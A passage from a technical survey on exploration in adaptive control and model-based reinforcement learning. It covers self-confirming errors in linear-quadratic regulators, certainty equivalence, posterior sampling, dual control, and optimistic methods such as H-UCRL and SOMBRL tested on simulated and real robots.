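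Checking predictions against results will not reveal lock-in on a decoy, because the decoy correctly predicts the results of every action the learner still takes. Posterior variance is more useful because an action the learner has abandoned keeps a wide posterior. An engineer can look for actions that could plausibly be better than the preferred one and test only those. This check requires posteriors that reflect the actual uncertainty. Moment updating narrows them too fast, so the check may miss the best action.

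## Linear control systems with unknown dynamics

A greedy controller can also get stuck on a wrong estimate when states and actions are continuous quantities, such as a voltage deviation and the correction applied to it. Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1970s in the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard model of a physical system that a controller must hold near a target.

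### The regulator and its best gain

In the simplest version, the state $x_t$ is a single number, the deviation from the target. It changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's input and $w_t$ is random noise with variance 1. The coefficient $a$ is the share of a deviation that persists without any input, and $b$ is the strength of the input's effect. Each step costs $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, and the aim is to minimise the average cost.

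The best controller is a fixed feedback rule, $u_t = -k x_t$, with a constant *gain* $k$. Under this rule the next state is $(a - bk)x_t$ plus noise. If the closed-loop response $a - bk$ lies between −1 and 1, deviations die away and the average cost per step is

$$J(k) = \frac{1 + k^2}{1 - (a - bk)^2}$$

Otherwise deviations grow without limit. To find the best gain, the controller solves the Riccati equation for the positive number $p$:

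$$p = 1 + \frac{a^2 p}{1 + b^2 p}, \qquad k^* = \frac{abp}{1 + b^2 p}$$

The solution $p$ is also the lowest possible average cost. With $a = b = 1$, this cost is 1.618, the best gain is 0.618 and the closed-loop response is 0.382.

A learner that does not know $a$ and $b$ can estimate them by least squares, choosing the pair that best predicts the observed states. With normal noise and a normal prior, the posterior mean differs from this estimate only through the influence of the prior. *Certainty-equivalent control* applies greedy selection to the estimated model, using the gain that would be best if the estimates were exact.

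### What a fixed gain reveals

As long as the gain stays at $k$, the input is always $-k$ times the state, so a model with coefficients $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ predicts a next state of $(\hat a - \hat b k)x_t$. The learner can therefore estimate only $a - bk$ from the data, because every pair with $\hat a - \hat b k = a - bk$ fits them equally well.

Suppose the true coefficients are $a = b = 1$, but the learner estimates $a = 0.770$ and $b = 0.5$. It solves the Riccati equation with these estimates and obtains a gain of 0.461. It predicts a response of 0.770 − 0.5 × 0.461 = 0.539, which matches the true response of 1 − 0.461 = 0.539. The average cost is 1.709, or 5.6 per cent above the optimum, and this excess lasts as long as the learner keeps the gain. The learner cannot detect its error from the response or from the average cost, which its model predicts to be about 1.71.

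In this system, each gain between 0 and 1 has exactly one self-confirming belief. Writing $c = 1 - k$ for the true response, it is

$$\hat b = \frac{k(1 - c^2)}{c(1 + k^2)}, \qquad \hat a = c + \hat b k$$

At a gain of 0.3, for example, the belief is $a = 0.760$ and $b = 0.201$, and the cost is 32 per cent above the optimum. These beliefs form a curve that passes through the true values of $a$ and $b$.

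Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, point out that such errors never lead a learner to underestimate the optimal cost of controlling the system. Once the learner has locked in to a self-confirming model, the cost predicted by that model equals the actual cost of the gain in use, which can't be lower than the true optimum.

### When certainty-equivalent control gets stuck

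The self-confirming beliefs form a curve in the plane of possible models. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) proves that these beliefs also have zero volume in larger regulators. This does not make lock-in improbable, because data collected under the current gain keep moving the estimate towards models that fit those data, and the estimate can settle on the curve.

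Changing the gain can prevent this. If the learner observes a response of 0.539 at a gain of 0.461 and a response of 0.2 at a gain of 0.8, the difference gives $b$ = 0.339/0.339 = 1, and then $a$ = 1. A certainty-equivalent learner changes its gain whenever it updates its estimates, so it gets some of this information without trying. With noise, its information about $b$ grows in proportion to

$$\sum_t x_t^2\,(k_t - \bar k)^2$$

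where $\bar k$ is the average gain. If the changes in gain shrink as $1/t$, their squares add up to a finite number, and the learner never determines $b$ however long it runs.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that a Bayesian learner can converge to a wrong estimate in a simpler problem with no state. The learner chooses an action $x$, observes $\alpha + \beta x$ plus noise, and sets its next action as a smooth function of its posterior. A small revision of its beliefs changes the action only slightly, which produces even less information. For almost every true parameter that meets the theorem's conditions, the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one.

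The theorem's main condition is that the action must respond to revisions that leave the predicted outcome unchanged. The regulator meets the corresponding condition, with the gain as the action. Raising $\hat b$ from 1 to 1.1 and $\hat a$ from 1 to 1.062 leaves the response at a gain of 0.618 unchanged, but raises the best gain by about 0.02. This is only an analogy, because the theorem does not cover a changing state. Campi and Kumar cite a direct result for regulators with a finite list of candidate models, where the least-squares estimate can converge to a false model with positive probability and leave the cost permanently above the optimum.

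The outcome changes if the input is not penalized, because the best gain is then $a/b$, which cancels the whole deviation in one step. A learner that wrongly believes $a = b = 0.5$ still computes the correct gain of 1. In *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985) proved that under this kind of control the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters, provided that no simpler controller does equally well. The learner therefore controls the system optimally, even though it may never find the true values.

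A learner that uses least squares does find the system's parameters, though very slowly. Liu (2026) shows in *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* that when the target is zero, the squared error of the parameter ratios that determine the feedback falls roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ steps, while the squared error of the parameters' common scale factor falls roughly as $1/\log n$. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the first error about a thousandfold but only halves the second. A constant non-zero target removes this difference, because holding the system there requires an estimate of the input's strength.

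### When greedy control learns fast

Whether greedy control works well depends on whether the errors it can't detect affect the gain. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives an exact condition. A system is *controller-identifiable* if every small change to the model that can't be detected under the best gain also leaves the best gain unchanged. For systems within about $T^{-1/4}$ of a known model, the best achievable worst-case regret over $T$ steps grows as $\log T$ if the condition holds and as $\sqrt{T}$ if it fails. If no small change to the model affects the gain to first order, regret stays bounded.

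The regulator with a costly input fails the condition when both coefficients are unknown, but meets it if either one is known. If the learner in the example knew that $a = 1$, it could infer $b = 1$ from a response of 0.539 at a gain of 0.461.

In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) extend the condition to systems where some or all inputs are unpenalized. They prove that when the condition holds, certainty-equivalent control has expected regret of order $\log^2 T$, after a random-input warm-up whose length grows as $\log T$. If all inputs are unpenalized, it is enough to know which directions of the state the inputs can push, but not how strongly. This covers systems with fewer inputs than states, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart.

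Ignoring constants, $\log^2 T$ is 85 after 10,000 steps, only slightly below $\sqrt{T}$, which is 100. After a million steps they are 191 and 1,000. Even then, a single run would not reliably show the difference, because random noise makes the total cost of even the optimal controller vary between runs by order $\sqrt{T}$.

Fast learning also depends on a correct assumed structure. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, obtain $\log^2 T$ regret without added exploration when ordinary noise provides enough information about the system. According to Liu's summary, a small error in the assumed structure adds a loss proportional to $T$ times the square of the error.

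### Small random inputs

When the condition fails, the learner has to experiment. The simplest method adds independent noise $\eta_t$ to the input, so that $u_t = -\hat k x_t + \eta_t$. The input is then no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so the learner can estimate $b$ from the input's effect.

Vignola and colleagues recount that in the 1980s Lai and Wei combined certainty equivalence with occasional probing inputs and obtained logarithmic regret for systems with unpenalized inputs. For regulators with penalized inputs, Mania, Tu and Recht showed in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that noise whose variance shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$ gives regret of about $\sqrt{T}$.

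A rough calculation explains this rate. Let $I$ be the sum of the squared random inputs, which add a loss proportional to $I$. The variance of the estimate of $b$ is about $1/I$. The loss from a wrong gain grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to $1/I$ per step, or $T/I$ over the whole run. Ignoring constants, the total loss is $I + T/I$, which is smallest when $I = \sqrt{T}$. Random inputs with variance $t^{-1/2}$ at step $t$ give an $I$ of this order, since their variances add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$.

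In general, better experiment design cannot remove this trade-off between information and regret. *Uninformative Optimal Policies in Adaptive LQR* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2020) shows that the learner's regret limits the information it can collect, so extra excitation always adds regret. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that, when both coefficients are unknown, no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ regret in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

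In the example, each random input adds an average of $(1 + b^2p)\eta_t^2 = 2.618\,\eta_t^2$ to the control cost. Over 10,000 steps, noise with variance $t^{-1/2}$ therefore adds about 520, while a learner stuck at a gain of 0.461 adds about 910. Over a million steps, the noise adds about 5,200 and the stuck learner about 91,000. In a task shorter than about 3,300 steps, the noise would add more cost than the error it is meant to correct.

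Faradonbeh and colleagues add randomness to the estimates of the dynamics instead of the inputs. Their learner perturbs its estimate by an amount that shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/4}$, computes a gain from the result, and keeps that gain until the amount of data has grown by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.2, it changes its gain about 50 times in 10,000 steps. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

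### Optimistic and sampled models

Self-confirming errors are always pessimistic, so favoring optimistic models can remove them. Campi and Kumar choose the model that minimizes the sum of its squared prediction error and a small multiple of its predicted optimal cost. The multiple grows without limit, but more slowly than $\log t$, so the added term eventually outweighs any fixed advantage of a pessimistic model but does not outweigh strong evidence.

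For the learner stuck at a gain of 0.461, the model $a = 1.461$, $b = 2$ fits the data as well as the learner's own model and has a lower predicted cost, 1.46 instead of 1.71. Adopting it changes the gain to 0.623. The model predicts a response of 0.214 at this gain, but the true response is 0.377, so the new data show that the model is wrong. Campi and Kumar prove that the average cost of their method converges to the optimum when the learner knows a bounded set that contains the true system.

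Posterior sampling draws a pair of coefficients from the posterior and uses the best gain for that pair. After many steps at a gain of 0.461, the posterior is narrow across the line of models that fit the data but wide along it. The learner might draw $a = 0.677$ and $b = 0.3$, which gives a gain of 0.294. Under this gain, the drawn model predicts a response of 0.589, but the true response is 0.706. Here too, acting on a wrong draw produces data that contradict it.

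The posterior also sets the size of these experiments automatically. If the estimate of $b$ has precision $V$, the random draws give the gain a variance proportional to $1/V$, so each step increases $V$ by an amount proportional to $1/V$. $V$ therefore grows as $\sqrt{t}$, the same rate that a designer of random inputs has to impose by hand.

Proving this $\sqrt{T}$ rate took longer for posterior sampling than for random inputs. In *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, Abeille and Lazaric (2017) proved only a $T^{2/3}$ rate for a fixed true system. Ignoring constants, that means a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million steps. Their proof requires the learner to draw optimistic models often, but each redraw changes the controller, and frequent changes add to the regret. Faradonbeh and colleagues reduced the rate to $\sqrt{T}\log^2 T$ for a learner that starts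 with a stabilising gain. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Kargin, Lale and colleagues that posterior sampling achieves $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. The slower rate was therefore due to the earlier analysis rather than to posterior sampling itself.

| Method | Main assumptions | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking random inputs (Mania and colleagues) | Stabilising start or very accurate first estimate | About $\sqrt{T}$ |
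| Randomised estimates (Faradonbeh and colleagues) | Stabilising start | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ |
| Posterior sampling (Abeille and Lazaric) | Fixed true system | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Posterior sampling (Faradonbeh and colleagues) | Stabilising start | $\sqrt{T}\log^2 T$ |
| Certainty equivalence after a warm-up (Vignola and colleagues) | Stabilising start, rough bounds on the system, controller identifiability | $\log^2 T$ in expectation |

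These rates are upper bounds with different constants and slightly different definitions of regret, so they cannot be used to rank the methods for a run of a few thousand steps.

### Gains that destabilise the system

A gain that is best for a sampled model can make the true system unstable. Suppose that a learner knows early on that $a = 1$, but its posterior for $b$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A certainty-equivalent learner computes a gain of 0.781 from the mean, which gives a true response of 0.219. A sampling learner draws a negative $b$ 16 per cent of the time, and then pushes in the wrong direction. If it draws $b = -0.2$, its gain is −0.905 and the true response is 1.905. A deviation of 1 then grows to about 630 in ten steps, and the cost of that step alone is over 700,000, compared with an optimal average of 1.6.

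A draw with the correct sign can also be dangerous. If the learner is unsure of both coefficients and draws $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.2$, it computes a gain of 2.13 to make up for the apparently weak input. The true response is then −1.13, so the state alternates in sign and grows. Certainty-equivalent control carries the same risk when its estimate is poor, but sampling also acts on models far from the mean.

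Keeping one sampled model for many steps helped the learner explore the ten-state chain, but in a linear system it lets the state grow for longer if the resulting gain is unstable.

Most algorithms start from a gain $k_0$ known to stabilise the system. Simchowitz and Foster's learner uses this gain until the uncertainty in its estimates falls below a safety margin computed from the estimated model, then switches to certainty-equivalent control.

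Vignola and colleagues also monitor the learner after the switch. It returns to $k_0$ permanently if the Riccati equation for its estimated model has no suitable solution, if the computed gain is too large, or if the squared state exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 100, the unstable gain of −0.905 would trigger the return after four steps. The threshold limits the damage but does not prevent it, because it triggers the return only after a large deviation.

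A permanent return can also cause high regret if the algorithm triggers it by mistake, because $k_0$ may be far from optimal. A 1 per cent chance of a mistaken return early in the run would add a term proportional to $T$ to the expected regret. Vignola and colleagues therefore make the warm-up long enough to reduce the probability of failure to about $1/T^2$. Jedra and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, use the stabilising controller only when needed, and prove that the total expected regret from the periods when it is in use is finite.

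Finding a first stabilising gain is a separate problem. Faradonbeh and colleagues describe a method that tries random feedback gains until it has a rough model, but the system may be unstable in the meantime. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) needs no initial stabilising controller, but the designer must supply a stable reference system that the controller can imitate.

Another option is to sample controllers instead of models. In *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) start from an existing control law, build a family of related laws around it and learn the control cost of each. They prove that the average squared state stays bounded, even for nonlinear systems. However, their regret bound has a constant part that learning does not remove, because the best control law may lie outside the family.

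### Dual control

Random inputs and posterior sampling explore without calculating how much an input will reveal about the dynamics. In *dual control*, which the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced in the 1960s, the controller chooses each input both for its effect on the state and for the information it provides. Two simple calculations show how accounting for this information changes the input.

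Suppose $a = 1$, the posterior for $b$ has mean $m = 0.5$ and variance $v = 0.25$, and only one decision remains. The expected cost of an input $u$, including the cost of the next state, is

$$(x + mu)^2 + v u^2 + u^2 + 1$$

The term $vu^2$ arises because a larger input makes the result less predictable. The best gain is $m/(1 + m^2 + v) = 0.333$, while certainty-equivalent control leaves out $v$ and uses 0.4. Control theorists call this reduction in gain *caution*.

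If more decisions follow, the input has a second effect. After the learner observes the next state, the variance of $b$ falls to

$$v' = \frac{v}{1 + v u^2}$$

An input of 0 leaves the variance of $b$ at 0.25, while an input of 2 halves it. When the state is exactly on target, a certainty-equivalent controller applies no input and learns nothing about $b$. A dual controller may *probe*, deliberately pushing the state away from the target, if better control later is worth more than the disturbance. Unlike VPI, dual control accounts for the information that the input would actually provide and how that information could be used in all later decisions.

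The exact dual controller is the Bayes-adaptive plan for the regulator, and the number of possible beliefs explodes in the same way. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe the most prominent approximation, which Bar-Shalom and Tse developed in the 1970s. It approximates the cost as quadratic near a planned path. It outperformed certainty-equivalent control on some problems, but it needed a lot of computation and was unwieldy for systems with more than one input.

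Even an exact dual controller may never learn the true system. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove this for their problem without a state. For any discount factor below 1 and almost every parameter that meets the theorem's conditions, there is probability one that an optimal learner never learns the true parameter. Near a self-confirming belief, the value of further experiments becomes too low to sustain the variation that learning requires.

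One of their examples is a central bank that steers inflation towards a target with a costly instrument. Suppose the target is 1, inflation equals the instrument setting plus noise with variance 1, and the cost of each step is the squared deviation from the target plus the squared setting. The best setting is then 1/2. A bank that believes inflation is 1/6 plus half the setting chooses 1/3, and inflation averages 1/3, as the bank predicted. Its expected cost per step is 1.56 instead of 1.50, and this loss may be too small to justify experiments.

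The same reasoning applies to the regulator stuck at a gain of 0.461. It loses 0.091 per step, or about 9 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. If its posterior standard deviation for $b$ is 0.05, halving the variance takes random inputs whose squares sum to 400, which adds a loss of about 570 according to its own model. Keeping the wrong gain is then the better choice. Minimizing regret instead favors experimenting over a long enough run, because regret does not discount later losses and the 0.091 per step eventually adds up to more than any fixed loss from experimenting.

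## Simulated and real robots with costly actions

A regulator with a slightly wrong gain still does most of its job. A robot that pays for every movement and earns a reward only at its goal can get stuck on a far worse policy, which is not to move at all. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, compared greedy planning, posterior sampling and optimistic planning on simulated robots of this kind. In each task the reward was

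$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{state}}(s) - \rho\, c(a)$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the action and $\rho$ is the *action penalty*. The learner knew this formula but had to learn the robot's dynamics.

### Why doing nothing is a local optimum

In the simplest task, a pendulum starts hanging straight down and the learner has 400 steps to swing it up. The learner earns up to 1 point per step while the pendulum is almost still and within about 18 degrees of upright, and practically nothing otherwise. Very small torques carry no penalty, but larger ones reduce the reward by up to $\rho$ per step.

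A learner that applies no torque to the pendulum scores zero. One that applies torque but fails to swing it to the top scores less than zero, so doing nothing is better than any slightly different policy. A planner that improves its policy by small changes can get stuck doing nothing, even with a perfect model of the pendulum.

An action penalty can deter a greedy planner that is unsure whether the swing-up will succeed. Suppose the swing-up takes 100 steps at the full penalty, after which the pendulum earns 1 point per step for the remaining 300. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, success earns a net 280 points and failure loses 20, so a greedy planner attempts the swing-up only if it estimates the probability of success to be above 6.7 per cent. With a penalty of 0.1 the threshold is 3.3 per cent, and with no penalty any chance of success is enough. A learner that has only seen the pendulum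 hanging may put the probability below the threshold, and while it leaves the pendulum still, it collects no data that could raise its estimate.

### Optimism through imagined controls

The three methods choose a whole policy for each episode. Greedy planning maximises the return averaged over the posterior, posterior sampling works like PSRL, and optimistic planning, like UCRL2, searches for the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest return. This joint search is usually intractable. Curi and colleagues made it practical with an algorithm called H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), which writes the plausible models as

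$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\Sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted next state, $\Sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction and $\beta$ sets how far the model may depart from $\mu$. The planner treats $\eta$ as extra controls that carry no penalty and can push the predicted state anywhere within the uncertainty. An ordinary greedy planner can solve this enlarged problem, and the robot then carries out only the real controls. The drawback is that $\eta$ adds one control per state variable. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 6 motors and 17 state variables, so the planner has to choose 23 numbers at each step instead of 6.

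Imagined controls reach outcomes that sampling rarely or never draws. Suppose the learner's prediction of the pendulum's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, and $\beta$ is 2. The imagined controls can add 0.1 per step, or 2.0 over 20 steps. If a sampled model's errors were independent across steps, they would mostly cancel, and their total would have a standard deviation of only 0.22. Even if each sampled model had the same error at every step, only 2.3 per cent of draws would add 2.0 or more. H-UCRL therefore plans for some very unlikely futures, but acting on those plans produces data from parts of the system that the learner has not visited.

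Curi and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes when the model is a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. However, their bound on regret includes a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. If the base is 1.1, this factor is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for a 400-step episode, which makes the bound too large to be useful for the pendulum.

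### Results at each penalty

With no action penalty, random variation was enough for all three methods to find the swing-up. The differences appeared when torque had a cost.

| Action penalty | Greedy planning | Posterior sampling | H-UCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 0.1 | Solved in some runs | Solved in at most one run in five | Solved |
| 0.2 | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |

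H-UCRL succeeded with two kinds of neural-network ensemble and with Gaussian processes. The results were similar on a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole. With a penalty of 0.2, H-UCRL found the manoeuvre after five episodes, while sampling found it in only one run, after the 35th episode.

Greedy planning was sufficient on two tasks with a seven-jointed robot arm. In Reacher the arm moves its tip to a target, and in Pusher it pushes an object to a target. All three methods performed equally well on both tasks at every penalty tested. The reward falls with the squared distance from the target, so even a small movement in the right direction increases it. Curi and colleagues also suggest that the arm is easy to control because it has more motors than the task requires.

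They then changed only the reward. In Sparse Reacher, the arm earns $e^{-d^2/0.45^2}$ at distance $d$ from the target, which is 0.37 at a distance of 0.45 but only 0.0001 at three times that distance. The new torque penalty rises steeply and then levels off, so a moderate push is penalized almost as much as the strongest one. H-UCRL now did better than the other two methods, especially at higher penalties. Since the arm was the same, the shape of the reward must have made the difference.

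On Half-Cheetah, H-UCRL learned faster at every penalty, including zero. At the higher penalties, greedy planning and sampling got stuck on poor policies.

The results on these simulated robots are averages over five random seeds. Five seeds are enough to distinguish a pendulum that swings up from one that never moves, but a moderate lead on Half-Cheetah is less certain.

### Why sampling failed

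The failure of posterior sampling surprised Curi and colleagues, since the method has strong guarantees. But those guarantees assume that the learner draws from the true posterior, and this learner drew one network at random from an ensemble of five. They tested several possible explanations on the pendulum:

- *Overconfident predictions.* The networks might have agreed too closely to provide any variety. But their disagreement about the next state did not shrink, and was at least as large as under H-UCRL.
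- *Too few networks.* Ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each found the swing-up in one run out of five at a penalty of 0.1, and never at 0.2.
- *Training on different data.* Each network gave random weights to the observations, which might have made its predictions inconsistent from step to step. Training all the networks on the same data gave nearly the same learning curves.
- *The wrong kind of model.* Two approximations to a Gaussian process also failed at every penalty above zero when the learner sampled from them, although optimistic planning succeeded with both.

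The most informative test used data that H-UCRL had collected. After the first, fifth and tenth episodes, they optimised a separate policy for each of the five networks. After the first episode, none of these policies swung the pendulum up, while optimistic planning with the same five networks did. At a penalty of 0.1, the best policy swung it up after ten episodes, so the optimiser could find the manoeuvre in a single model once the model was accurate enough. At a penalty of 0.2, none of the policies swung it up within ten episodes.

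Curi and colleagues conclude that five networks can represent uncertainty about the next state but not about a whole trajectory. One network may be favourable near the bottom of the swing and another near the top. H-UCRL can combine the two because it uses the ensemble's full range at every step, while a sampling learner must keep one network throughout. Covering every combination of 5 networks over 10 steps would take 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, complete models.

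This calculation overstates what sampling requires. A true posterior would not contain every combination, because the pendulum's response in one position gives information about its response in the next. To explore well, a sampling learner needs only a reasonable chance of drawing a model in which the swing-up works. The early ensemble contained no such model, so drawing from it again could not help. The experiments are evidence against sampling from a small ensemble, but not against exact posterior sampling.

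The free imagined controls may also have made the optimiser's job easier. Early on, when uncertainty is large, they can lift the imagined pendulum with little real torque, which gives the optimiser a way out of the policy of doing nothing that it would not have with a sampled model.

### Sampling optimistic rewards

Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, combined sampling with optimism. Their algorithm, HOT-GP, also has to learn the reward function. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state and the reward jointly, including the correlation between them. Each simulated step has two parts:

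1. The learner draws a reward from its predicted distribution, leaving out everything below a chosen percentile.
2. It sets the next state to the average it would expect if that reward were the true one.

For normal distributions the second part is

$$\hat s = \mu_s + \frac{\text{Cov}(s', r)}{\text{Var}(r)}\,(\hat r - \mu_r)$$

Suppose the learner predicts a position of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If it samples a reward of 3, the predicted position shifts to 1.4. If the model ignored the correlation, the predicted position would stay at 1.0, and the learner would pair a high reward with a position where it had expected a lower one.

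The percentile starts at 10 and rises during training to 30, 50 or 70. This raises the average drawn reward from 0.2 standard deviations above the prediction to 0.5, 0.8 or 1.2. Bayrooti and colleagues increase the optimism over time because early reward estimates are unreliable.

Tests on a version of Sparse Reacher with an even sparser reward used penalties from 0 to 0.5. HOT-GP learned much faster than MBPO, a method that trains its policy on short simulated sequences from an ensemble of networks. Within 37,500 steps, HOT-GP matched the best performance that soft actor-critic reached in a million. Adding optimistic rewards to MBPO without the correlation helped much less. In a simple U-shaped maze, greedy planning did as well as HOT-GP, but in a larger maze with dead ends, greedy planning learned nothing useful.

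These results do not settle how well posterior sampling works, because the study did not test the ordinary form, which uses one unbiased model per episode. Like HOT-GP, the learner it labels "Thompson sampling" draws from the optimistic part of the reward distribution. The two differ only in that this learner draws the next state at random, while HOT-GP uses the average next state. In the larger maze, it kept up with the best version of HOT-GP at first, but its performance then declined.

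The comparison with H-UCRL is weak too. HOT-GP did better on a task where a robot has to visit valuable areas, but the study's version of H-UCRL chose the best of five random perturbations instead of optimising them. It also had very little optimism, because its $\beta$ of 0.01 let each imagined control shift the prediction by at most a hundredth of a standard deviation.

### Adding uncertainty to the reward

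Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use neither sampled models nor imagined controls. Their learner plans with the average model $\mu_n$ and adds the model's uncertainty to the reward:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_n \,\lVert \sigma_n(s_t,a_t) \rVert\right]$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the next state and $\lambda_n$ is the weight on exploration. The method plans greedily when $\lambda_n = 0$ and explores without regard to the task when $\lambda_n$ is very large.

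Unlike VPI, this uncertainty bonus rewards exploration even where the information could not change the policy. On the pendulum, it provides reward between hanging still and standing upright. If swinging a little higher than before earns a bonus of 0.5 per step, the bonus outweighs a movement penalty of 0.2. The bonus shrinks as the learner becomes familiar with that height, which makes the next unfamiliar height more attractive.

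Sukhija and colleagues prove that if $\lambda_n$ is large enough, the value of any policy including the bonus is at least its true value. The learner is then optimistic without having to search over models. For systems that a Gaussian process can represent, the regret after $N$ episodes is at most

$$O\left(\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where $\Gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ episodes could provide about the dynamics. For a common choice of Gaussian process, $\Gamma_N$ grows as $(\log N)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of state and action variables. Even with $d = 3$, and ignoring constants, the bound on the average regret per episode begins to fall only after about 163,000 episodes. It guarantees eventual success but does not explain fast learning.

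On a pendulum and on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL and two greedy planners. On the pendulum, SOMBRL trained in 30 minutes and H-UCRL in 90. When Sukhija and colleagues added SOMBRL's exploration bonus to MBPO, it solved sparse-reward tasks on which the greedy versions failed. It also worked on a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 motors, for which H-UCRL would need 88 controls.

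They also added the bonus to Dreamer, a method that learns to act from camera images by planning in a learned model. The two versions performed about equally on most tasks. When actions had a cost, ordinary Dreamer failed to solve two tasks, cart-pole and spinning an object with a finger, while the version with the bonus earned much more reward. The bonus slowed learning on two other tasks, probably because those tasks needed less exploration than the automatically chosen $\lambda_n$ produced.

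PETS, one of the greedy baselines, simulates trajectories with randomly chosen networks. It is still greedy, rather than a form of posterior sampling, because it chooses actions by their average return across the simulations. SOMBRL's results therefore show an advantage over greedy planning but not over posterior sampling.

### A car that learned to park

Sukhija and colleagues also tested the bonus on a real radio-controlled car, which had to drift into a parking position. The learner started with a rough physical simulation as its prior and earned a reward only when the car was fairly close to the target. The weight $\lambda_n$ fell steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first ten episodes, after which the learner was purely greedy.

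The car learned the manoeuvre in 20 real episodes with the bonus. Without it, the same method worked in only one of five attempts, and in the other four the car ended up staying at its starting position. Five attempts is a small sample, and even if the version with the bonus had succeeded in all five, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

Simulations of the car support the result. With a reward that guided the car from far away, the two versions performed about equally. As the reward became sparser, the greedy version got worse and eventually failed completely. A designer who can supply a more informative reward may therefore not need the bonus. The 20 episodes also depend on the simulated prior, so they do not show how long the car would take to learn without it.

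### Learning in continuous time

Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, extended the bonus to systems that change continuously. Their algorithm, COMBRL, learns the rate at which the state changes instead of the next state, and chooses the policy that maximises

$$\int_0^T \frac{r(s,a) + \lambda_n \lVert \sigma_{n-1}(s,a)\rVert}{1+\lambda_n}\, dt$$

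Dividing by $1+\lambda_n$ keeps the total on a similar scale but does not change which policy is best. The regret bound is $O(\sqrt{I_N^3\,N})$, where $I_N$ is the largest sum of squared uncertainties the learner could encounter along its trajectories in $N$ episodes.

$I_N$ also depends on when the learner takes measurements. Taking a fixed number per episode always leaves gaps between measurements, where the model may stay uncertain. One schedule that keeps $I_N$ small enough takes $n$ equally spaced measurements in episode $n$, or 5,050 in total over 100 episodes.

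With Gaussian processes, COMBRL matched or exceeded the performance of OCORL, an earlier optimistic method that uses imagined controls, in about a third of the computing time. With neural networks and ten seeds per task, it did better than both PETS and planning with the average model, most clearly on tasks with sparse rewards or weak motors. Again, COMBRL was not compared with posterior sampling.

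Iten and colleagues also measured the effect of $\lambda_n$. A moderate bonus improved the learned model's performance on new tasks without reducing it on the original task, while a very large bonus reduced performance on the original task. A learner that ignored the reward completely did best on the new task in all seven environments. An uncertainty bonus is therefore more useful when the robot's goal may change, because the learner also explores things that don't matter for its current task.

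### Too much exploration

*Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) argues that both optimism and posterior sampling explore too much when the model is a neural network. The best policy for a sampled or optimistic model can change sharply from one episode to the next, and many of the resulting trials rule out few of the possible models.

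The alternative, CDPO, first finds the best policy for the model that fits the data most closely. It then looks for a similar policy with the highest average return over the posterior. Both steps are greedy, but a limit on the difference between the two policies keeps the updates small.

All the methods eventually solved the pendulum, as they did in Curi and colleagues' test without a penalty. On Half-Cheetah, CDPO learned faster than H-UCRL and posterior sampling and reached a higher final reward. But removing the limit on policy changes worsened its performance, so some of the advantage may come from steadier optimisation rather than less exploration. Curi and colleagues' greedy planner was a different algorithm from CDPO, which may be why it fell behind H-UCRL on the same robot.

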